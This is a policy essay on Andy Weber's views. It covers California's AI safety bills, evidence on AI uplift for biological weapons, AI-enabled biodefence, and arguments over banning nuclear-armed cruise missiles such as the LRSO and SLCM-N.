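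OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to its author, State Senator Scott Wiener. The company argued that biological and similar weapons are a matter of national security, and that federal agencies have the expertise to deal with them. It also argued that states competing for the same few specialists would dilute that expertise, and that differing state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California.

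Senator Scott Wiener answered the same day in a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024). He agreed that Congress would ideally handle the issue but doubted that it would. He pointed out that OpenAI had not criticised any provision of the bill in its letter and had already promised to do the testing the bill required. He added that companies could not escape the law by moving, because it applied to anyone doing business in California. He cited Weber's endorsement as evidence that the bill would strengthen national security.

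OpenAI was right that the federal government holds most of the knowledge of biological weapons, much of it classified. But its argument depended on the government acting and keeping its experts. By late 2026 Congress had not passed a law regulating frontier models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the White House had as many as 30 people working on biological security at the end of Biden's term and lost much of that expertise to staff cuts early in Trump's second term. In August 2026 it was trying to strengthen its defences again, partly because officials feared that AI would make deadly pathogens easier to create.

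The California Senate gave SB 1047 its final approval by 29 to 9, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out models by cost and size, when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. This objection is serious in biology, because some models that design proteins or genomes cost far less than $100 million to train. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that the veto message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He said the veto left the companies with no binding restrictions from US policymakers.

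Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety policies, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The listed routes to such harm include expert-level help in creating or releasing a biological weapon. SB 53 omits the outside audits in SB 1047, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) makes the more basic criticism that the law does not require a developer who finds a catastrophic risk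 to reduce it.

SB 53 also does less than SB 1047 to address theft, the concern that led Weber to support the earlier bill. Developers must describe how they secure unreleased models, but the law sets no minimum level of security. Weber's endorsement of SB 1047 does not show what he thinks of SB 53.

### Help for novices

Weber's first claim about AI is that it spreads dangerous instructions more widely. This is easy to accept, but it is harder to show that the instructions let an untrained person do the work. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much more able a person is to carry out a harmful task with an AI model than with other available sources.

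*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports the best direct test so far, a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. One group had AI models and the other had only the internet. The tasks resembled steps in producing a virus from genetic material. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet group, a difference that was not significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but chance could explain those differences.

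The result is evidence against the idea that the chatbots of mid-2025 could turn anyone into a weapons maker. It does not rule out a smaller effect, because the percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other. The models tested are also more than a year old.

Anthropic's judgement of its newer models is more worrying. In September, *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) treated the model as having reached the lower of the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological risk, which concerns help with known kinds of weapons. The company later judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that tests of this kind would warn of a sudden jump in ability.

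These judgements are compatible with the trial. A model may contain enough information to help with a weapon while its user still fails in the laboratory, and a company may add safeguards as a precaution before anyone has shown that a novice could succeed. The trial also lends some support to an objection that House Science Committee Democrats raised against SB 1047. They said methods for testing models were too immature to build a law on, and that federal rules should control the physical tools needed to make a weapon. If laboratory work stops most novices, controls on materials and equipment address the problem directly, though they would do much less against a government with its own laboratories.

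### Help for states and skilled scientists

Weber's second claim, about state programmes, is more plausible because a state already has the trained staff and equipment that the novices lacked. Wiblin, introducing a January 2026 interview with the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange, cites Anthropic research in which biologists with doctorates did meaningfully better on weapons-relevant tasks with AI assistance. The effect grew with each generation of models. Moulange told 80,000 Hours he worried that AI could help even Russia build something worse than anything in nature.

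There is much less public evidence about actual weapons programmes. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) recounts that in September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users had hidden their countries while asking Claude for help in enhancing pathogens or toxins. The cases show that people are trying to get such help, but not that a government was behind the requests. Hiding a location is weak evidence of a weapons plot, because Anthropic does not offer Claude in China or Russia and anyone using it there has to disguise where they are.

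Scientists have also used AI to produce new viruses. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, treats this as a sign of what is coming. But a new virus still has to be made into a weapon. The Soviet programme needed tens of thousands of people, partly because it had to produce agents in bulk and load them onto weapons. The attack Weber describes on a base in Guam would need far less material, but its agent would need carefully chosen effects. Such an agent seems closer to Anthropic's higher threshold than to its lower one, and Anthropic does not think its models have reached the higher one. A state might develop such an agent sooner with specialised biological models, which Sherwood-Randall and colleagues treat as a separate problem from general-purpose models.

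California's laws can do little about this second danger, because they do not bind a government that trains its own model. Protecting American models from theft would help only while they are better than what the thief already has. The remaining option is an international agreement, but Lewis (2026), *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, dismisses calls for one as disconnected from reality. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit*, written for the two presidents' meeting in September 2026, is more hopeful and urges them to start work. It also suggests that perception may drive the risk more than capability does. A government might well expand its weapons research because it believed AI had given a rival an advantage, even if it had not.

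### AI as a defence

Weber's third claim is that AI strengthens defence. He told The Steady State about the Pentagon's Indo-Pacific Biodeterrence Sprint, which is meant to have systems for detecting biological attacks in place at 25 sites in the region by the end of the year. He wants investments like this to be large and visible so that adversaries notice them. However, the number of sites does not measure how quickly the systems would detect an engineered agent or how often they would raise false alarms.

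AI could help with both problems by sorting through the genetic fragments in a sample. Annett, DiEuliis and Giordano (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, list detecting unusual bioengineering as one way AI could support the Biological Weapons Convention. Such detection would partly address Nabi's complaint that health agencies look mainly for variants of known pathogens.

AI helps drug and vaccine development less than it first appears to, because human trials and production held up the COVID-19 vaccines, not design. AI will shorten the wait only if it can replace some of the trials or speed up production. An attacker does not have to prove that a pathogen is safe, so for a time the same advance in AI may help the attacker more than the defender.

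### Present threats and possible ones

Arnold and Mauroni (2026), in *Possible Is Not Plausible*, think AI gets too much attention compared with existing threats. April Arnold has worked on arms control compliance for the US government, and Al Mauroni has spent 40 years in chemical and biological defence. They complain that hypothetical AI-enabled weapons dominate the headlines while Russia uses chloropicrin, a choking agent, in Ukraine and China's military rethinks biological warfare. They accept that worries about AI may be valid, but they do not want them to displace attention to existing threats until someone has produced a threat assessment or decision framework that goes beyond proof of concept.

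Their main reason is money. They say the Pentagon's budget for chemical and biological defence has been roughly flat for 20 years, so preparing for each new imagined weapon spreads the same funds more thinly and weakens the defences troops actually have. The government has also closed or shrunk many of the offices that could tell a plausible scenario from a merely possible one, and stopped funding a University of Maryland database of attempts by terrorists and other non-state groups to use such weapons. Arnold and Mauroni suggest that AI companies worried about the risk could help pay for the database.

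They do not mention Weber, and their criticism only partly applies to him. His concern about AI is mainly about states that he believes already have weapons programmes, and in the same interview he discussed Russia's use of chemical weapons in Ukraine. But his Guam scenario is the sort of untested story they object to. They also criticise the loose use of the word "biothreat", which allows defence money to be spent on natural disease. Weber's plan to fight pandemics and weapons with the same tools is open to that criticism.

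The case for acting early is that defences take a long time to build. Guerra wants a layered system in place before AI-enabled weapons are "demonstrably effective", because by then people would already have died. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, calls for more than voluntary safeguards, with clear triggers agreed in advance so that governments know when to act. Evidence about AI also goes out of date quickly. Hong and colleagues ran their trial in the summer of 2025 and published it in February 2026, and by September Anthropic was treating a newer model as able to help with known weapons.

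Arnold and Mauroni are right to ask for better evidence before the Pentagon moves money away from existing defences. Their argument gives less reason to delay rules for AI developers, because testing a model and guarding it against theft cost the defence budget almost nothing. Repeating the novice trial with each new generation of models would also provide some of the evidence they want.

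## Nuclear-armed cruise missiles and the risk of nuclear war

Weber thinks the nuclear weapons most likely to start a war are the smaller ones, on missiles that also carry conventional explosives. He is most concerned about nuclear-armed cruise missiles, small pilotless aircraft that fly low all the way to their targets. He told Wiblin and Harris that nuclear-armed countries should concentrate on eliminating them, whether they are launched from ships, aircraft or the ground. He worries less about large ballistic missiles because early warning systems can detect their launch.

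### How one missile could start a nuclear war

Nuclear and conventional cruise missiles look the same in flight, and nobody can tell which has arrived until it hits, as van der Meer and Parthemore (2016) point out in *Revive Arms Control and Start with Nuclear-Armed Cruise Missiles*. Suppose that Russian radar, during a crisis, picks up an American cruise missile heading for a military headquarters near Moscow. A conventional warhead would wreck a building, but a nuclear one might kill the people who could order a response. A typical cruise missile covers about 15 km a minute, so if the radar first detects it 150 km away, Russia's leaders have ten minutes to decide. If they wait, they may lose control of their forces, but if they fire nuclear weapons and the warhead turns out to be conventional, they will have started a nuclear war. Philip Hammond, then Britain's defence secretary, gave much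 the same reason in 2013 for not putting nuclear cruise missiles on British submarines.

Weber often lists the missiles' faults together, but only some of them support this argument. A low yield (a small explosion) may tempt a government to use a weapon, but some bombs and submarine-launched ballistic missiles also have low yields. Range hardly matters to him, since he wants a ban at any range. Ambiguity about the warhead makes a mistake possible, and short warning makes the mistake more likely by leaving no time to check. Although the missile is slow, the warning is short because it flies too low for most radars to detect until late.

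However, ambiguity can mislead only a government that has seen the missile. *Long-range nuclear cruise missiles and stability* (1992) describes the separate danger of a small attack that goes undetected until the warheads arrive, destroys the other side's bombers on the ground, and badly damages its command system. A government that fears such an attack has a reason to strike first in a crisis, even if every cruise missile is nuclear. Weber makes this argument too. He says that Pentagon planners' greatest fear was a Russian submarine off the Atlantic coast destroying the government in Washington without warning, and that Moscow has the same fear about American missiles. This argument is at least as strong as the one about ambiguity, and critics have said less about it.

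Other weapons are also ambiguous, such as the B-2 bomber, which Weber would keep. It has dropped conventional bombs in several wars and also carries nuclear ones. Unlike a cruise missile, however, a bomber can be recalled. Weber adds that a missile that fails may land intact, and someone could then retrieve its nuclear warhead.

### From an op-ed to a treaty proposal

Weber traces the idea of a ban to a NATO meeting he co-chaired in Brussels in 2010, where a Norwegian defence official proposed that governments worry less about total numbers and try to eliminate one whole class of weapon. In October 2015, a year after leaving the Pentagon, Weber took up the idea in the *Washington Post* with William J. Perry, a former defence secretary who had led the development of the existing American air-launched cruise missile in the 1970s. Their article, *Mr. President, Kill the New Cruise Missile*,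 urged President Obama to cancel that missile's replacement and to challenge other nuclear powers to give up such missiles or, in the case of China and India, not to deploy them.

In the 2018 policy brief *Nuclear-Armed Cruise Missiles Should be Banned*, Weber wanted ten to fifteen countries to begin with a political pledge. He thought China might join because it had not deployed such missiles and would have nothing to dismantle. He believed France would give up replacing its missile if Russia agreed to a global ban. He reported a surprisingly warm reception from senior officials in Tokyo, Seoul, Beijing, Berlin, Paris and other capitals, but the meetings were private, so his account is the only evidence readers have.

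Weber developed the proposal in a journal article, *Cruise Control* (Weber and Parthemore, 2019), and in an opinion piece in The Hill, *Nuclear ‘cruise control’ can stop a spiraling new arms race*. The opinion piece suggested that the United States and Russia negotiate first and leave room for others. The model was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which both countries destroyed their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The United States left that treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it. *Is Change Coming?* (Parthemore and Weber, 2020) proposed a narrower first step, a ban on nuclear warheads for ground-launched cruise missiles only.

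A ban on nuclear-armed cruise missiles would be hard to verify because they resemble conventional ones, which is also why they are dangerous. Inspectors would have to confirm that thousands of conventional missiles carried no nuclear warheads. Weber calls this "challenging but doable" and points to 1980s research on inspecting missiles at sea. A government that did not trust the inspections would still face the ten-minute problem.

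### The two American missiles

The Long-Range Standoff weapon, or LRSO, is a stealthy nuclear cruise missile for Air Force bombers, meant to replace the air-launched missile that Perry developed, which entered service in the early 1980s. According to Parthemore (2017), the plan was for about 1,000 new missiles to replace 575 old ones. Hans Kristensen, who tracks nuclear arsenals for the Federation of American Scientists, could not explain the increase. In *LRSO*, he estimated that flight tests would use about 180 missiles over 30 years, leaving 300 to 400 with no obvious purpose. Raytheon has been developing the LRSO under a contract awarded in 2021, and the Air Force has planned to start production in 2027 and have the missile in service around 2030.

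The nuclear sea-launched cruise missile, or SLCM-N, is at a much earlier stage. The Navy removed its predecessor, a nuclear Tomahawk, from its vessels in the early 1990s and later retired it. The first Trump administration proposed a new missile in 2018, the Biden administration tried to cancel it in 2022, and Congress revived it in the defence act for 2024, according to Chen's *存在核攻击误判风险，美海军核巡航导弹项目争议不断* (2026) in China's *Global Times*. The Navy formally launched the programme in December 2025. In October 2026 it chose companies to build prototypes, according to Naval Today's *US Navy picks companies for nuclear-armed cruise missile prototypes* (2026). Satam (2026) reported in *U.S. Navy Contracts Raytheon to Advance Development of Submarine-Launched Nuclear Cruise Missile* that Raytheon announced an agreement on 24 November to develop its design. The Navy plans to put the missile on Virginia-class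 attack submarines.

Funding for the missile has been erratic. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Defense Spending Rises by More Than 17 Percent* describes a Pentagon plan to spend $2 billion on it in a single year, up from $150 million the year before, although the listed items did not add up to that total. The money came from a special budget bill. The regular request for 2027 included no money for the missile, and Senator Deb Fischer warned that the Navy might miss the 2032 deadline Congress had set, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Fischer criticizes lack of SLCM-N funding, discourages reconciliation process* (2026). ExchangeMonitor's *Williams* (2026) reported that the head of the agency that builds the warhead said work was ahead of schedule and that he expected to ask for money in 2028.

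### What Weber would keep, and sole purpose

Weber supports a world without nuclear weapons as a distant goal, but he does not want the United States to disarm now. He borrows Sam Nunn's comparison of this goal to the summit of Everest, which is hidden in cloud and can be reached only through a series of base camps. Banning cruise missiles would be an early step. The long-range ballistic missiles on submarines would be among the last weapons to go, because an enemy cannot easily destroy them and has little reason to fear a surprise attack from them. In 2018 he also wanted to keep stealth bombers armed with the B61-12 bomb and take the old B-52 off nuclear duty.

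Weber is less supportive of the land-based missiles. He and Parthemore call the planned upgrade of these missiles incredibly expensive and say the force has come far too close to catastrophic accidents, but they consider cruise missiles the more urgent problem. They also object to the W76-2, a low-yield warhead that the Navy has put on some submarine-launched ballistic missiles.

Weber connects this to his call for a sole-purpose policy, which would limit nuclear weapons to deterring nuclear attacks, including those on allies. He told Wiblin and Harris that under such a policy the smaller weapons become unnecessary and "all you need are the ballistic missiles". That seems to exclude the bombers he had wanted to keep three years earlier.

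The conclusion also does not follow from sole purpose alone. If Russia used one small nuclear weapon against a NATO army, a small nuclear reply would be a response to a nuclear attack, which the policy allows. Parthemore and Weber partly concede this when they warn that the Pentagon could claim its whole existing plan already fits the policy. Sole purpose does exclude nuclear retaliation for chemical, biological, cyber or conventional attacks. That matters for SLCM-N because Vice Admiral Johnny Wolfe, who runs the programme, justifies it in *FY 2027 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities* (2026) partly as an answer to "strategic non-nuclear attacks". To rule out limited nuclear replies to nuclear attacks as well, Weber needs the further claim that limited nuclear options are useless or harmful.

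Weber had hoped for more from the Obama administration's 2010 review of nuclear policy. By his account, Robert Gates, the defence secretary, was fairly conservative, and some officials argued that the United States needed nuclear weapons to deter Syria from using its chemical weapons on its neighbours. The administration retired the nuclear Tomahawk but did not adopt sole purpose. Weber says the review left open whether to replace the air-launched missile, while Kristensen writes that it reaffirmed an earlier decision to do so. The published review supports Weber, since it ordered a study of whether to replace the missile and, if so, how. But planning for the LRSO went ahead while Weber was staff director of the Nuclear Weapons Council, and he says only that he and his allies "fought our battles internally".

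In 2021 Weber expected Biden to adopt sole purpose and urged him to cancel the LRSO at once. Biden did neither, and his administration's 2022 review rejected sole purpose as too risky.

### Launch authority and nuclear winter

The danger of a misread warning depends partly on who decides whether to launch. Weber took part in many launch exercises at the Pentagon. He says the president deals directly with Strategic Command, which controls the weapons, and that the defence secretary can advise the president but cannot veto a strike. Weber thought it "very, very possible" that a strike would have gone ahead if Donald Trump had ordered one in his last two weeks in office in 2021.

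Specialists agree about the legal authority but are less sure what officers would do. Robert Kehler, a retired general who had led Strategic Command, told senators in 2017 that the military would not carry out an illegal order. Weber accepts that officers could refuse on those grounds but says he "wouldn't count on that", and nobody has tested whether they would. His doubt seems most justified in a crisis, when a president responding to an apparent attack would have a plausible legal case and officers would have minutes to consider it.

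Weber is more confident about nuclear winter, the cooling that could follow if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight. He says there is "no question" that a massive use of nuclear weapons would cause one, calls it a near species-ending event, and says most people in the field accept this. But scientists disagree about how much soot the fires would produce and how high it would rise. The height matters because soot stays in the upper atmosphere for years, while rain soon removes it lower down. Researchers at Los Alamos, a US weapons laboratory, calculated in 2018 that a limited war between India and Pakistan would have little lasting effect on the climate. Climate scientists at Rutgers University and elsewhere dispute that, and in 2022 estimated that famine after a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, though even that would leave more than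 two billion alive. Weber also says that governments have neglected the research and should pay for new modelling, which is hard to reconcile with his certainty.

### The case for the missiles

Defenders of the missiles say a threat must be believable to deter. Russia might not believe that an American president would respond to one small nuclear weapon used on a battlefield by destroying Russian cities and risking the destruction of American ones. A limited weapon would give the president an option between that and doing nothing. Deaile and Mauroni (2015), two employees of an Air Force research centre, add in *Why We Still Need a Nuclear-Armed Cruise Missile*, a direct reply to Perry and Weber, that a ballistic missile launch would unmistakably escalate a war.

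Weber answers that Putin only has to suspect that the large missiles might come. He also thinks a limited nuclear war would become a full one within minutes, so preparing for one just makes first use more likely. Neither side can prove its case, since no two nuclear powers have fought such a war. Parthemore and Weber reply more practically that the United States can already carry out limited strikes. This is true, but partly because of weapons they want to remove. When the Biden administration argued that existing and planned forces were enough without SLCM-N, it listed the W76-2, the current air-launched missile and the LRSO among them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear-Armed Sea-Launched Cruise Missile (SLCM-N)*. Without these, the main limited option left on that list would be bombs dropped by aircraft.

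Deaile and Mauroni argue that no bomber is invisible to radar, that stealth becomes less effective over time, and that countries such as Russia keep improving and exporting their anti-aircraft missiles. A cruise missile lets the crew fire from far outside the range of these defences. Weber replies that conventional cruise missiles can now destroy the defences, and that the new B-21 stealth bomber can then deliver a nuclear bomb. Kristensen agrees and notes that the Air Force planned to buy about 5,000 of the conventional missiles. But the longer-range version reaches about 1,100 km, while Kristensen estimates 2,500 to 3,000 km for the LRSO, so crews would have to fly much closer before firing. Weber also gives little reason to expect that the B-21 will evade Russian and Chinese radar for decades, as his plan requires.

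Both sides calculate that 30 B-52s with 20 missiles each could carry 600 warheads. Deaile and Mauroni value this capacity as insurance if other weapons fail, while Weber sees it as a force that could be used for a surprise attack. Kristensen reported that the Air Force was cutting each bomber's load to 12 missiles, which would reduce the total to 360.

Deaile and Mauroni also challenge the ambiguity argument. The United States opened its wars in Yugoslavia, Afghanistan and Iraq with cruise missiles of types that had nuclear versions, and nobody mistook them for a nuclear attack. These cases are weak evidence, because none of the three countries had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A somewhat better test came in March 2024, when a Russian cruise missile aimed at Ukraine crossed Polish airspace for 39 seconds and NATO did not treat it as a nuclear strike. Governments evidently consider context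 as well as radar data when they assess an incoming missile. But Weber's scenario concerns a war between nuclear powers, in which the context would make a nuclear attack seem more plausible.

Supporters of SLCM-N say it would reassure allies in Europe and Asia that doubt American protection. Wolfe stresses that submarines could keep nuclear weapons in a region without a host country's permission. Weber replies that allies value the large strategic forces but do not want to become the site of a limited nuclear war, or a target because American missiles are nearby. His evidence dates from 2018, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and he admitted that European governments were reluctant to oppose the missiles in public. Still, a bomber landing at an allied base provides more visible assurance than a hidden submarine.

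Al Mauroni now partly agrees with Weber. In *A Fairwell to the Nuclear Sea-Launched Cruise Missile*, Mauroni (2026) opposes SLCM-N and asks why nuclear bombers that needed a day or two to respond would deter China any less. This argument against the Navy's missile makes the Air Force's more important.

### After New START

The New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed inspections. Weber wanted it extended, and in 2021 Biden and Putin extended it for five years. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Its terms did not allow a second extension, and the Arms Control Association's *Life After New START* dismisses the other ideas for saving it as ranging from impossible to implausible. Nothing had replaced it by November, when Mauroni wondered whether arms control inspections would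 ever return.

New START did little to restrain the missiles Weber worries about. It did not cover sea-launched cruise missiles, and it counted each bomber as one warhead however many it carried, so 600 missiles on thirty B-52s would have counted as 30 warheads. Its expiry hurts his proposed ban on cruise missiles mainly because the United States and Russia no longer routinely inspect each other, and the ban would need inspections more than New START did. Albertson (2026), in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn’t*, wants the next treaty to focus on inspections and information sharing, without numerical limits. Such a treaty would restore the means of verifying Weber's ban but would not include the ban.

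Weber has suggested using the new American missiles as bargaining chips, as the United States did with the missiles it deployed in Europe in 1983 and traded away four years later for the Soviet ones. The LRSO would be hard to trade now because the air-launched missile it replaces is due to retire around 2030. SLCM-N would be easier to trade because the Navy does not yet have it. Mauroni expects the Democrats, who won both houses of Congress in November 2026, to cancel it. That would give Weber one of the two cancellations he has asked for, but leave the United States with less to offer Russia in return for a ban.
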